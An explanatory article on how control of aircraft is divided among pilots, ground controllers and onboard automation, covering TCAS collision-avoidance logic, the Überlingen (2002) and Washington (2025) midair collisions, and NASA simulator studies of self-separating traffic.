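# Shared control of aircraft by pilots, ground operators and automation in common airspace

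## How control of aircraft is divided in shared airspace

Shared airspace is airspace that aircraft under different pilots, operators or software use at the same time. An airliner, a private aeroplane, a cargo aircraft whose pilot sits on the ground and a delivery drone may all cross the same city within an hour. Several parties can decide where most of these aircraft go next. A pilot steers the aircraft, a controller on the ground gives instructions that keep it apart from others, and onboard software holds its course and warns of traffic.

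Responsibility for keeping aircraft apart depends mainly on which of two sets of rules a flight follows. Under visual flight rules, pilots look out of the window and stay "well clear" of each other, a distance they judge for themselves. Under instrument flight rules, which airliners use and which allow flight in cloud, a controller maintains separation, a specified minimum distance between aircraft. Both kinds of traffic share much of the airspace, so pilots flying under instrument rules must still look out for other aircraft when the weather allows.

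### One flight, stage by stage

On a cargo flight between two cities under instrument rules, the pilot on board and the controller divide the work as set out in the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities*, part of the US regulator's manual for pilots. Before departure, the controller issues a clearance that fixes the route and altitude. The pilot acknowledges it, and asks for a change if it is unclear or looks unsafe. At take-off, the controller may choose the direction and first heading, while the pilot works out whether the aircraft will clear the terrain. En route, the controller can turn the aircraft by assigning a heading. The pilot must comply promptly but question any heading that seems wrong. The autopilot usually does the steering.

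Near the destination, the controller may ask a pilot who can see the aircraft ahead to keep clear of it by eye. A pilot who accepts becomes responsible for separation from that aircraft until the two flight paths diverge, and must promptly tell the controller if they lose sight of it. The controller clears the approach based only on known traffic. If the runway is still not visible at the decision height, the pilot breaks off the landing. The controller can also order the pilot to break off the landing.

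Under US regulations, the pilot in command is "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). The duties of the pilot and controller still overlap in many places. The FAA intends this overlap so that if one of them fails, the other may catch the error.

A remote pilot flies the aircraft from the ground over a radio or satellite link, and often talks to the controller through a relay on the aircraft. In *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1*, a NASA study of who should be responsible for automated separation, Lacher, Wing and colleagues (2025) note that US military and security agencies have flown aircraft this way under instrument rules for more than two decades. Rules for routine civil flights were still in preparation when they wrote. If the link fails, neither the remote pilot nor the controller can command the aircraft,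 so its software has to fly it and keep it clear of others.

A remote pilot cannot look out of the aircraft for other traffic, so an uncrewed aircraft must rely on detect and avoid, the equipment and rules for finding other aircraft and staying clear of them. One possible source of data is ADS-B, a radio system by which an aircraft broadcasts its position. ADS-B covers only aircraft with a working transmitter, so cockpit displays that use it show most nearby traffic but not all.

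Small drones near the ground mostly fly without an air traffic controller. Their operators can use UTM, automated traffic management run by connected software services. These services compare the blocks of airspace each operator plans to occupy and flag any overlap for the operators to resolve. Competing delivery companies already work this way over Dallas. Part 108, the general US rule for drones flying beyond their pilots' sight, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

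### Three layers of protection

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, divides collision protection into three layers, which differ mainly in how much time remains before two aircraft would collide.

Planning covers the period from days to tens of minutes ahead. Authorities design routes, limit the number of aircraft entering a busy area and space out arrivals. For drones the main tool is strategic deconfliction, which removes conflicts between flight plans before take-off or well ahead of time. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation if neither aircraft changes course. Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2* that ICAO wants planning to cut the next layer's work to a manageable level, not to remove every conflict, because planning alone would use airspace inefficiently.

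The next layer is separation, which keeps aircraft from passing too close to each other and works from tens of minutes to seconds ahead. A controller who sees from the flight plans that two aircraft will pass too close in eight minutes tells one of them to turn. Under visual flight rules, pilots keep apart by eye, with far less warning.

Collision avoidance acts in the last seconds, after separation has failed. On airliners, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and issues resolution advisories, which are instructions such as "climb" or "descend".

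ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) requires collision avoidance, the last layer, to be independent of separation, so that it does not rely on the equipment whose failure it has to make up for. It also bars anyone from counting collision avoidance when calculating whether separation is safe enough. Some people had proposed recovering the cost of collision avoidance equipment by letting aircraft fly closer together. ICAO rightly rejected the idea, because if normal operations were safe only because of the last layer, no protection would remain when those operations broke down. The layers must also be compatible, meaning that the actions of one do not compromise the other. This is harder to guarantee, since two independent systems can easily produce different answers.

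Engineers have so far automated mostly planning, with UTM, and the final minute or so before a possible collision, with TCAS and detect and avoid systems. Controllers still handle the period in between, mostly by voice. Present detect and avoid systems extrapolate from another aircraft's position and velocity without access to its flight plan, so they predict that an aircraft about to turn will fly straight on. According to Lacher and colleagues, this limits them to predicting tens of seconds ahead, or a minute or two at best.

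### Dividing a task between people and machines

Function allocation is the assignment of each task, and the authority to do it, to a person or a machine. *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, a 2022 NASA paper by Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, first splits a task into four steps: acquire the information, assess it for problems, plan a solution, and act. Different parties can take different steps. For example, a controller's computer may predict a conflict and the controller may choose a turn to resolve it, but only the aircraft can carry out that turn.

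They then place each task on two axes. The first is how much of it is automated:

- Human control: a person does everything.
- Shared control: the machine helps, and acts only with a person's approval.
- Supervisory control: the machine acts without approval and informs the person, who can step in at will.
- Automated control: the person becomes involved only when the machine calls for it, for instance because its own performance has dropped below a set level.
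- Fully automated control: the task never needs a person.

The second axis is how centralised control is. At one end, a central party, such as the controller, does the whole task. With each step away from that end, the central party has a smaller role. It first collaborates with the parties at the edge, then delegates to them but can intervene, then can intervene only if they invite it to, and finally has no role. The scheme applies at more than one level, so the remote pilot is at the edge in relation to the controller but at the centre in relation to the aircraft.

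The two axes are independent, which is the main reason to have both. When pilots fly by eye far from any control tower, control is fully distributed and almost entirely manual. If one computer steered every drone in a city, control would be centralized and automated.

Sakakeeny and colleagues apply the scheme to separation for uncrewed aircraft and find that the right allocation changes as the time left to act decreases. The table shows who would have the main authority to detect a conflict and choose the solution.

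| Situation | Conflict well ahead | Less time left | Last moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One remote pilot per aircraft | Controller | Remote pilot | Aircraft |
| Remote pilots each handling several aircraft | Remote pilot | Ground station software | Aircraft |
| Command link lost | Aircraft | Aircraft | Aircraft |

In the top row, the controller is no longer involved once there is too little time to assess the conflict and radio an instruction, and the remote pilot is no longer involved once there is too little time to react. A remote pilot with several aircraft answers controllers more slowly, so authority moves towards software one stage sooner. This comes from reasoning, not experiment. The framework does not specify the boundaries in seconds, and its designers say it is an open question when relying on the remote pilot stops being safe. They provisionally assume that a controller's software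 will never separate aircraft without the controller.

Numbered levels can also mislead designers. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, complained that her students hear of a level five and set out to design to it. A real mission has several levels at once, which vary by task and phase of flight. The NASA scheme avoids this problem only if its users apply it task by task.

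### Shared and traded control

In the narrow sense, shared control means that two parties act on the aircraft at the same time, while traded control means that one hands over to the other. A control stick that pushes back when a remote pilot steers towards an obstacle is shared control, because the person and the software both apply force and the person can override the software by pushing harder. Control is traded when an autopilot disconnects and leaves the pilot to fly, or when a controller asks a pilot to keep clear of another aircraft by eye. Usage of "shared control" varies. In the NASA framework it refers to a machine that needs approval, while *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) uses it for every kind of joint arrangement, including supervision.

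The weak point of trading is the moment of exchange. Many autopilots compensate for a fault until they can do so no longer and then disengage, which, as Eraslan and colleagues observe, may return the aircraft to the pilot at the worst possible time. Their remedy is to show the pilot how much reserve the autopilot has left. For each actuator, the device that moves a control surface, the reserve is

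c = 1 − |u| / u_max

where u is the control input and u_max its physical limit. An actuator working at 80 percent of its limit has a reserve of 0.2. A pilot who watches that number fall can take over, or adjust the autopilot's settings, before it reaches zero.

### Who answers for what software does

Authority is the right to give orders or make decisions, and responsibility is the obligation to complete an assigned task. Lacher and colleagues take these definitions from the standards body ASTM and add accountability, the obligation to answer for what a responsible party did or failed to do. Authority and responsibility can pass to a machine, but they argue that accountability has to stay with a person or an organisation.

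Suppose a pilot sets the autopilot to hold 10,000 feet, and a fault lets the aircraft drift up towards another one. The pilot is still responsible for the result, even though the software moved the controls, because the pilot delegated the task, had a duty to monitor it and could have taken it back at any moment.

Accountability is harder to assign when people cannot directly override the automation. The remote pilot of a Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, can send it new waypoints but cannot move its control surfaces directly. The computers that run most modern jet engines have no manual override at all. Lacher and colleagues use aircraft maintenance as a model. A pilot is responsible for checking that a mechanic has signed the logbook, the mechanic for the repair, and the airline for hiring and training the mechanic. They expect accountability for automated separation to shift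 in the same way from pilots and controllers to the company operating the aircraft, and perhaps to its suppliers of traffic data. These researchers want regulators to approve automated separation, and existing visual and instrument flight rules still leave the final decision to people. But the principle behind their proposal, that people should answer for an outcome at the point where they could have affected it, seems sound.

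### How coordination fails

Overlapping duties provide redundancy but also make contradictory commands possible. A controller may tell a pilot to descend just as the collision avoidance software orders a climb, as happened before two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. US regulations now list the software's order, called a resolution advisory, among the few grounds on which a pilot may depart from a clearance, along with an emergency and an amended clearance, according to eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*. International procedures quoted in *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, release the controller from responsibility for separating the aircraft once it leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, or once the pilot reports one. The aircraft can leave its clearance before the pilot reports the advisory, so a controller may have lost responsibility for it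 without yet knowing. The FAA's *Briefing Guide* (2020) records that participants in a 2019 safety meeting concluded that the US instructions to controllers on this point were open to misinterpretation.

Missing or late information is a more common and less dramatic problem. Some aircraft do not appear on radar, and a busy controller may not warn pilots about those that do. A satellite link delays a remote pilot's response to every instruction.

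Delay contributes to overload. When traffic is heavy, controllers give priority to keeping aircraft separated and drop other services. A remote pilot flying several aircraft may have to listen to several controllers on different frequencies, and a NASA-sponsored working group feared that such a pilot would confuse one aircraft or controller with another.

A handover can fail without a fault in either party if the receiving party gets control too late or without knowing the state of the aircraft.

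Some aircraft operate outside the system, such as a private aeroplane with no ADS-B transmitter or a drone whose operator has not joined a traffic service. When an uncrewed aircraft loses its control link, a controller can direct the traffic under control out of its way, but cannot direct a pilot who is flying visually without radio contact. Better coordination among the participants does little to solve this problem, so the uncrewed aircraft has to use its own sensors to avoid such traffic.

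### Three ways of checking

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to show that a model of a system always meets a stated requirement, such as that the software in two converging aircraft never orders both to climb. In model checking, a program starts from every permitted initial situation and follows every possible next step, including lost messages and late pilot responses, until no new situations remain. It either finds no violation or produces the exact sequence of events that leads to one. In theorem proving, a person and a program build a proof step by step from stated assumptions. This takes more labour but can cover infinitely many cases, such as every speed within a range. Neither method covers situations outside the model, such as a pilot who takes ten seconds to respond when the model assumes at most five.

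Researchers use human-in-the-loop simulation to measure how long pilots actually take. In these simulations, real pilots or controllers work with simulated traffic or a simulated aircraft. Eraslan and colleagues tested their reserve display this way and found that the aircraft followed its intended path more closely and kept more control in reserve. Their participants were one airline pilot with 2,600 flight hours and several university students they had trained. The test shows that people can use the display, but not how a tired crew would perform with it on an ordinary night, and so small a group is unlikely to reveal rare errors.

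Operational evidence comes from real flights, and Wing and colleagues propose gathering it by starting automated separation with generous distances, counting losses of separation per flight hour, and reducing the distances as the record builds up. Demonstrating a low collision rate directly would take a great deal of flying. By a standard statistical rule, n flight hours without an event show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out more than one collision per ten million hours takes about thirty million hours without one. Losses of separation are far more frequent, so counting them gives an answer sooner, but somebody then has to model how often they end in a collision. It is also unsettled whether automation should meet an absolute safety target or only match people. There is no firm benchmark for matching people because, as Wing and colleagues note,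 nobody has quantified the collision risk that remains today after pilots have watched for other aircraft or controllers have kept them apart.

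## Two midair collisions: Überlingen in 2002 and Washington in 2025

Collisions involving airliners are too rare to calculate a reliable rate, but investigators can often reconstruct one to the second from the recorders on board. Over Überlingen in 2002, an airliner's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their software's advisory to climb, and hit an aircraft that was also descending. Near Washington in 2025, an airliner's software had detected the helicopter in the airliner's path, but its designers had prevented it from issuing instructions so close to the ground.

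### How TCAS II works

TCAS II is the version of TCAS that issues resolution advisories as well as warnings. In 1989, the FAA adopted a rule requiring TCAS on large airliners, three years after an airliner and a small private aeroplane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Europe phased in its own requirement from 2000 and allowed no more exceptions after September 2001, nine months before the Überlingen accident.

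The system needs no equipment on the ground. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The delay of each reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing. From the change in distance the software works out the closing speed, and from that the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

τ = r / v

where r is the distance and v the closing speed. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or 0.25 nautical miles per second, so 35 seconds of warning is 8.75 nautical miles. If one airliner is overtaking another by 60 knots, the same 35 seconds is only 0.58 nautical miles, and a slight turn could bring them together much sooner than the formula predicts. TCAS therefore uses a modified time:

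τ_mod = (r − D²/r) / v

Here D is a fixed distance, 1.1 nautical miles for resolution advisories at normal cruising altitudes. The modified time reaches zero when the aircraft are D apart, however slowly they are closing. In the head-on case, the correction triggers the advisory only about half a second earlier.

The software issues an advisory when this time falls below a set limit and the aircraft would also pass too close vertically. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), on the Überlingen collision, by the German accident investigators (BFU), gives the limits above 20,000 feet as 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 35 seconds for a resolution advisory. A traffic advisory is a spoken "traffic, traffic" and a yellow symbol on the display. Pilots use it to look for the other aircraft and get ready, but must not manoeuvre in response to it alone.

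Resolution advisories are only vertical because TCAS measures altitude well but bearing poorly. After "climb, climb", the pilot has five seconds to start a gentle pull-up and should reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute. In the remaining 30 seconds, the aircraft climbs about 700 feet. If the other aircraft descends at the same rate, they pass about 1,400 feet apart.

That result depends on the two aircraft moving in opposite vertical directions, so their computers coordinate over a data link between the transponders. The first computer to detect the conflict selects a direction and sends a message that prevents the other from selecting the same one. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number switches.

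The first advisory can stop working if a pilot reacts slowly or the other aircraft does something unexpected. TCAS II can then strengthen the advisory to call for a climb or descent of 2,500 feet per minute, or reverse it, so that a descending crew hears "climb, climb now". Both aircraft's advisories have to reverse together, or the two crews would again be told to move in the same direction.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

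Shortly before midnight local time, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They were converging at right angles at 36,000 feet. Germany had delegated control of this airspace to the Swiss centre in Zurich.

Two controllers were on the night shift in Zurich, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15 (all times for this accident are in UTC, two hours behind local time). Managers had tolerated this practice for years. The remaining controller handled all of Zurich's upper traffic at one workstation. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen from the next workstation, on a different radio frequency. His assistant was not qualified to control aircraft.

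Technicians were working on the centre's computers that night. From 21:13 the radar displays ran in a fallback mode without visual conflict warnings. From 21:23 the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off, and the backup line had a fault. The controller tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. The written instructions for the work did not explain how it would affect his equipment. A coordinator sat nearby to help controllers and technicians work together, but nobody had told the controller what the coordinator's role was.

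A conflict warning appeared at the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe 128 seconds before the collision. Controllers there tried eleven times to phone Zurich. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach.

The Zurich controller had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev to descend if the two aircraft were to stay 1,000 feet apart. He gave the instruction one minute later, at 21:34:49. The table is based on the BFU's reconstruction and starts with the first warning in the cockpits.

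| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory, 9.9 nautical miles apart. |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet. The message lasts almost eight seconds. |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing. The Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down. |
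| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's pilot disconnects the autopilot and starts to descend. |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out the advisory to climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing. |
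| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller does not hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people die. |

The software worked as designed. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the first pair of advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them.

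The order of events helps to explain why the Tupolev crew did not follow the TCAS advisory to climb. The controller's instruction to descend came first, when a traffic advisory had already led them to expect a manoeuvre. Before he had finished speaking, the pilot in command, an instructor in the right-hand seat, told the pilot flying to descend. The advisory to climb therefore contradicted a decision the crew were already carrying out. Only a copilot with no official function on the flight pressed them to follow it, and the controller's second instruction cut the discussion short. The controller also said the Boeing was ahead to the right when it was ahead to the left, so the instructor seems to have searched the wrong part of the sky. The crew had studied TCAS in a classroom and a parked aircraft, but never in a simulator, and according to their airline they had never received a significant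 advisory in flight.

Their manuals did not settle whether to follow the controller or the TCAS advisory. The Tupolev's flight manual called controllers' instructions and visual lookout the most important means of avoiding collisions, but elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. The TCAS manufacturer described its product as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow an advisory that contradicted a clearance. One ICAO document ruled out manoeuvring against an advisory, while another left the choice to the pilot's best judgement. European guidance from 1998 stated plainly that the advisory should take precedence. The BFU listed this inconsistent guidance among the systemic causes, along with the staffing at Zurich. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company,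 accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

Both aircraft carried version 7 of TCAS II, which could reverse an advisory. Its logic had a gap when two aircraft moved in the same vertical direction and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. Neither was then clearly above the other, and the software's predictions were still based on both crews complying. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart vertically. Engineers had drafted a correction, CP 112, before the accident. When Eurocontrol reran the encounter with CP 112, the software reversed the advisories, so that the Boeing was to climb and the Tupolev was to continue its descent. The aircraft then passed at a sufficient distance, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed.

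### What changed afterwards

ICAO rewrote its procedures for pilots in November 2003. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against it. The advisory takes priority because the software coordinates the advisories in the two aircraft. Each advisory is safe only if the other crew follows its own, and a controller's instruction to one aircraft does not change the advisory in the other.

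A later form of the CP 112 correction went into version 7.1 of TCAS II, whose technical standard appeared in 2008. The new logic checks whether the aircraft are moving as advised. If one is not, it can reverse the advisory given to the crew who are complying, which is sensible because that crew is the one likely to respond. European rules required airliners already in service to have version 7.1 by December 2015. US rules still accept older versions, and the airliner in the 2025 Washington accident had version 7.0.

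Manufacturers also began to automate the manoeuvre. In 2002 the Boeing's pilots had to disconnect the autopilot and steer by hand, keeping an instrument's needle out of the red band. Airbus later introduced an autopilot mode, first on the A380 in 2009, that carries out the advisory while the pilots monitor it and can take over. This removes slow and exaggerated reactions. It would not necessarily have saved the Tupolev, whose pilot had just switched off the autopilot's control of pitch to obey the controller.

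### Should controllers see the advisories?

None of these reforms provides a way to notify controllers of an advisory. In 2002, TCAS equipment already had a function to send its advisories to the ground, but nobody had activated it. The German investigators recommended that ICAO develop such a link.

The argument for sending collision-avoidance advisories to controllers automatically starts with the Überlingen controller's second instruction. He repeated his order to descend seven seconds after the Tupolev's crew received an advisory to climb, because he did not know about it. The Boeing's crew could not report their own advisory for 23 seconds because other transmissions were blocking the frequency, and the Tupolev's crew never reported theirs. An automatic message would not have to wait for a clear frequency or for a pilot with time to speak. A controller who received it could stop giving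 instructions to both aircraft and warn others nearby.

Opponents of showing collision-avoidance advisories to controllers worry about delay and responsibility. Zurich's radar picture refreshed every twelve seconds. A refresh at 21:35:00 might have shown the advisory three seconds before the controller spoke again, but if the message had missed that refresh, the next one came nine seconds after he spoke. A display would also show what the software had advised, not what the pilots were doing, so the Tupolev's label would have read "climb" as it descended. A controller's responsibility for separation ends when the aircraft leaves its clearance or the pilot reports the advisory, and the message could arrive before either event. A controller who stopped giving instructions at that point could leave the aircraft with nobody separating it if its crew ignored the advisory. The international federation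 of controllers will accept such a display only under conditions that include clear legal responsibility and no delay in the display.

Some national services now show advisories to their controllers, though ICAO does not require it. The benefit is probably smaller than it would have been in 2002, because pilots must now disregard a controller's instruction that contradicts an advisory. But the Tupolev's copilot lost his argument when the controller repeated his instruction, and a hesitant pilot today could still be swayed. That seems a good reason to have the display, provided the rules define exactly when responsibility passes from the controller to the pilots.

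### Washington, 29 January 2025

The second collision happened below 300 feet, half a mile from Reagan National Airport. A US Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying south along the Potomac at night for a pilot's annual night vision goggle evaluation. American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita with 64 people on board, was approaching from the south. This account follows *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

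One controller in the tower was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, work that the tower could also split between two controllers. The helicopter pilots used a separate radio frequency, so they and the jet's crew could hear the controller but not each other. About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, to make room for departures between arrivals. The captain reluctantly agreed. To line up with runway 33, the jet had to swing out to the east and turn left across the river, over the helicopter's route.

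Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a jet circling to runway 33. The word "circling" is missing from the message on the helicopter's recorder. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft whose lights were approaching in the dark. The helicopter's instructor pilot replied that they had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, in which the pilot keeps clear of the other aircraft by eye. The controller approved, which made the crew responsible for avoiding the jet. The NTSB concluded that they had never positively identified it.

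An automatic conflict alert went off in the tower 26 seconds before the collision. Six seconds later the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during this instruction, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again reported the aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation. Six seconds before the collision, the instructor asked the other pilot to move left, guessing that the controller had asked because they were over the middle of the river. The jet's crew pulled up about one second before impact. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

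### A route with almost no margin

The helicopter was on Route 4, which ran along the east bank of the river with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The route passed beneath the final approach to runway 33, and no procedure kept helicopters off it while aeroplanes were landing there. FAA staff testified that they had never designed the helicopter routes to separate helicopters from aeroplanes, but most of the Army pilots whom investigators interviewed believed that staying at or below the published altitude kept them clear of aeroplanes. The charts that airline pilots used did not show the helicopter routes.

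In March 2025, investigators calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path. Barometric altimeters infer height from air pressure and are never exact, so the Army's maintenance check accepted errors of up to 70 feet. The Army's flying standards also allowed pilots to deviate from their altitude by up to 100 feet. A crew could therefore lose all 75 feet of separation while meeting both standards.

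The cockpit recording contains signs of this uncertainty. About four minutes before the collision, the pilot gave their altitude as 300 feet and the instructor said 400. Later he told her she was at 300 and should come down, and she answered that she was going down to 200. At impact the helicopter was at about 278 feet. The NTSB listed the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter error among the causes. It also asked the Army to warn them that external fuel tank mountings, which this helicopter carried, can add to the error. More accurate altimeters would have helped, but 75 feet is too little vertical separation between a helicopter and a jet.

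### Why the jet's crew received no instruction

About 20 seconds before the collision, at a height of 448 feet, the jet's TCAS issued a traffic advisory about the helicopter. It could not issue a resolution advisory, because TCAS II blocks them all below about 900 feet when an aircraft is descending.

Engineers set this limit to prevent false alarms. Early equipment could not detect whether another aircraft was on the ground, so aeroplanes waiting to take off triggered advisories in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders transmit this information, which would have made a lower limit possible, but nobody lowered it.

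The pilots heard only the words "traffic, traffic", with no indication of where the helicopter was. To find it, they would have had to look down at a display during a night turn close to the ground, then search for its lights among those of the city. They did not mention the advisory to each other. The NTSB simulated the collision with ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, modified to issue advisories at lower altitudes, and found that the risk of collision in this encounter fell by more than 90 percent. A lower altitude limit would also produce more advisories when pilots have little height to spare, so the NTSB asked the FAA to establish that the lower limit is safe before requiring it.

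The helicopter had no built-in collision warning. Its crew carried tablets with an application that could have given an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots seldom watched the tablets at low level, and the sound did not reach their helmets. The helicopter was also not broadcasting its position by ADS-B. The lack of broadcasts attracted much attention after the accident but made no difference to the jet's crew, whose aircraft could not receive them. The jet's TCAS was already tracking the helicopter by other means.

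### Who could have acted in time?

At Überlingen, two authorities gave contradictory instructions, so a rule about which one to follow was a fitting remedy. That rule would have changed nothing in Washington, where the crews received no resolution advisory and each person and machine involved lacked either a piece of information or the power to use it.

The helicopter crew had accepted responsibility for staying clear, but they were apparently watching the wrong lights. The jet's crew could have broken off the landing at any moment, but the controller never told them about the helicopter, and the traffic advisory did not show them where to look. The jet's software had the helicopter's distance and altitude but was designed not to issue avoidance instructions at that height.

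The Washington controller came closest to having both the information and the authority to prevent the collision, but he seems to have lacked the time and attention to use them well. He could see the two aircraft on radar, a conflict alert first sounded 26 seconds before the collision, and he could have ordered either crew to turn or climb. He first asked a question, and part of the order he then gave was lost. The NTSB found that safety alerts to both crews could have led them to avert the collision. It attributed the lack of these alerts to the workload of the combined positions and to the tower having no method for judging when combining them became too risky. Conflict alerts also sound the same however dangerous the situation is, and the NTSB wants the FAA to change that.

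The Zurich controller, like the one in Washington, was doing the work of more than one person and moving between two groups of aircraft on separate frequencies. He turned back to the Airbus once he saw the Tupolev descending; the Washington controller similarly accepted a second assurance that the helicopter crew could see the jet. In both accidents, pilots reported seeing another aircraft at night but could not judge its path. The Tupolev crew could see the Boeing's lights for almost a minute, but the BFU concluded that nobody could have estimated the Boeing's altitude from them.

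Only the FAA had the information, the authority and years in which to act. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, a group of controllers at the Washington tower proposed moving Route 4 east, away from the approach to runway 33. Members recalled raising it again later, and one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no written reply. In 2022 the group asked for warnings on the helicopter chart at three places with a high risk of collision, including the one where the accident later happened. The FAA's charting office refused because "hotspots" applied only to movements on the ground. The FAA also had to review the chart every year but could not produce records of having done so. It removed the stretch of Route 4 near the runway 33 approach from its charts on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the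 accident.

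## Simulator experiments on dividing traffic between controllers and automation

Controllers can share traffic with another authority in two main ways, mixing and segregation. Mixing puts both kinds of aircraft in the same airspace, where the controller keeps some of them apart and the others keep themselves apart with onboard software. Segregation gives each authority its own region. Mixing allows direct routes, but when aircraft under different authorities converge, everyone involved has to know which aircraft must turn. Segregation prevents most of these encounters but requires detours, and it fails if the boundary is in the wrong place when an unexpected aircraft arrives.

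Researchers have tested both designs in human-in-the-loop simulations. NASA simulated airliners at high altitude, while Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands simulated drones around an airport, so their results do not directly show which design is safer.

### How free flight works

In 1995 RTCA, a US body that develops aviation standards, proposed "free flight", in which crews choose their own path and speed within limits set for safety and traffic flow. Its main attraction was greater airspace capacity. A US controller handles a block of airspace called a sector. Each sector has an alert threshold for the number of aircraft in it, which was about 18 in the high-altitude sectors that NASA studied. If crews keep their own aircraft a safe distance from others, an extra aircraft should add little to the controller's work.

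*Comparison of Ground-Based and Airborne Function Allocation Concepts for NextGen*, by Wing, Prevot and colleagues, describes cockpit software that NASA tested in 2010. Each aircraft uses ADS-B to broadcast its position, its velocity and the next points where it will turn, climb or level off. The software uses these broadcasts to predict the paths of surrounding aircraft ten minutes ahead, and compares them with its own aircraft's path. It updates the predictions at least every ten seconds.

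When the software finds a conflict, built-in right-of-way rules determine which aircraft must give way. The software alerts that aircraft's crew first, and alerts the other crew later only if the conflict remains. The delay makes it unlikely that both crews will manoeuvre at once, whereas TCAS computers coordinate by exchanging messages. The pilot can usually choose between a sideways and a vertical change of route, and loads the chosen one into the flight computer. When less than five minutes remain, or four for the aircraft with right of way, the software offers only immediate turns, climbs or descents. A pilot who wants a new route for another reason, such as turbulence, must check it with the software first.

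### Mixed traffic in 2004

In 2004 two NASA research centres, Ames in California and Langley in Virginia, jointly tested self-separating aircraft in the same airspace as aircraft managed by controllers. Richard Barhydt and Parimal Kopardekar reported the results, and Lee, Prevot and colleagues (2005) analysed the controllers' side in *Impact of Free Maneuvering Aircraft on Ground-Side Operations in Mixed Airspace*. Four certified controllers each worked one sector on the routes into Dallas, and a fifth assisted them. Three of the sectors were at high altitude. Twenty-two airline pilots flew 21 of the simulated aircraft, and simulation staff, helped by software, flew the rest.

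The crew of a self-separating aircraft was responsible for avoiding every other aircraft, including managed ones. Controllers only had to keep managed aircraft apart from each other. Their screens showed self-separating aircraft with short, unobtrusive labels. A conflict between a self-separating and a managed aircraft appeared on the screens only if the self-separating crew had not resolved it three minutes before the predicted loss of separation. The crew was supposed to resolve it at least two minutes before the predicted loss. Controllers could call the crew about such a conflict but did not have to.

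In one condition the controllers managed all the aircraft. In another the total stayed the same, but about a quarter of the aircraft separated themselves. The last two conditions had the same reduced number of managed aircraft, with progressively more self-separating ones. The researchers ran each condition five times and analysed four of the runs.

| Condition | Peak aircraft in the Amarillo sector | Late conflicts shown to controllers | Losses of separation |
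|---|---|---|---|
| All managed | 26 | Not applicable | 3 |
| Mixed, same total | 26 | 28 | 4 |
| Mixed, more traffic | 35 | 54 | 5 |
| Mixed, most traffic | 44 | 88 | 7 |

The count of late conflicts covers only those between a self-separating and a managed aircraft, and it excludes the earliest runs because of data recording problems. The losses of separation cover only aircraft that participants flew or controlled.

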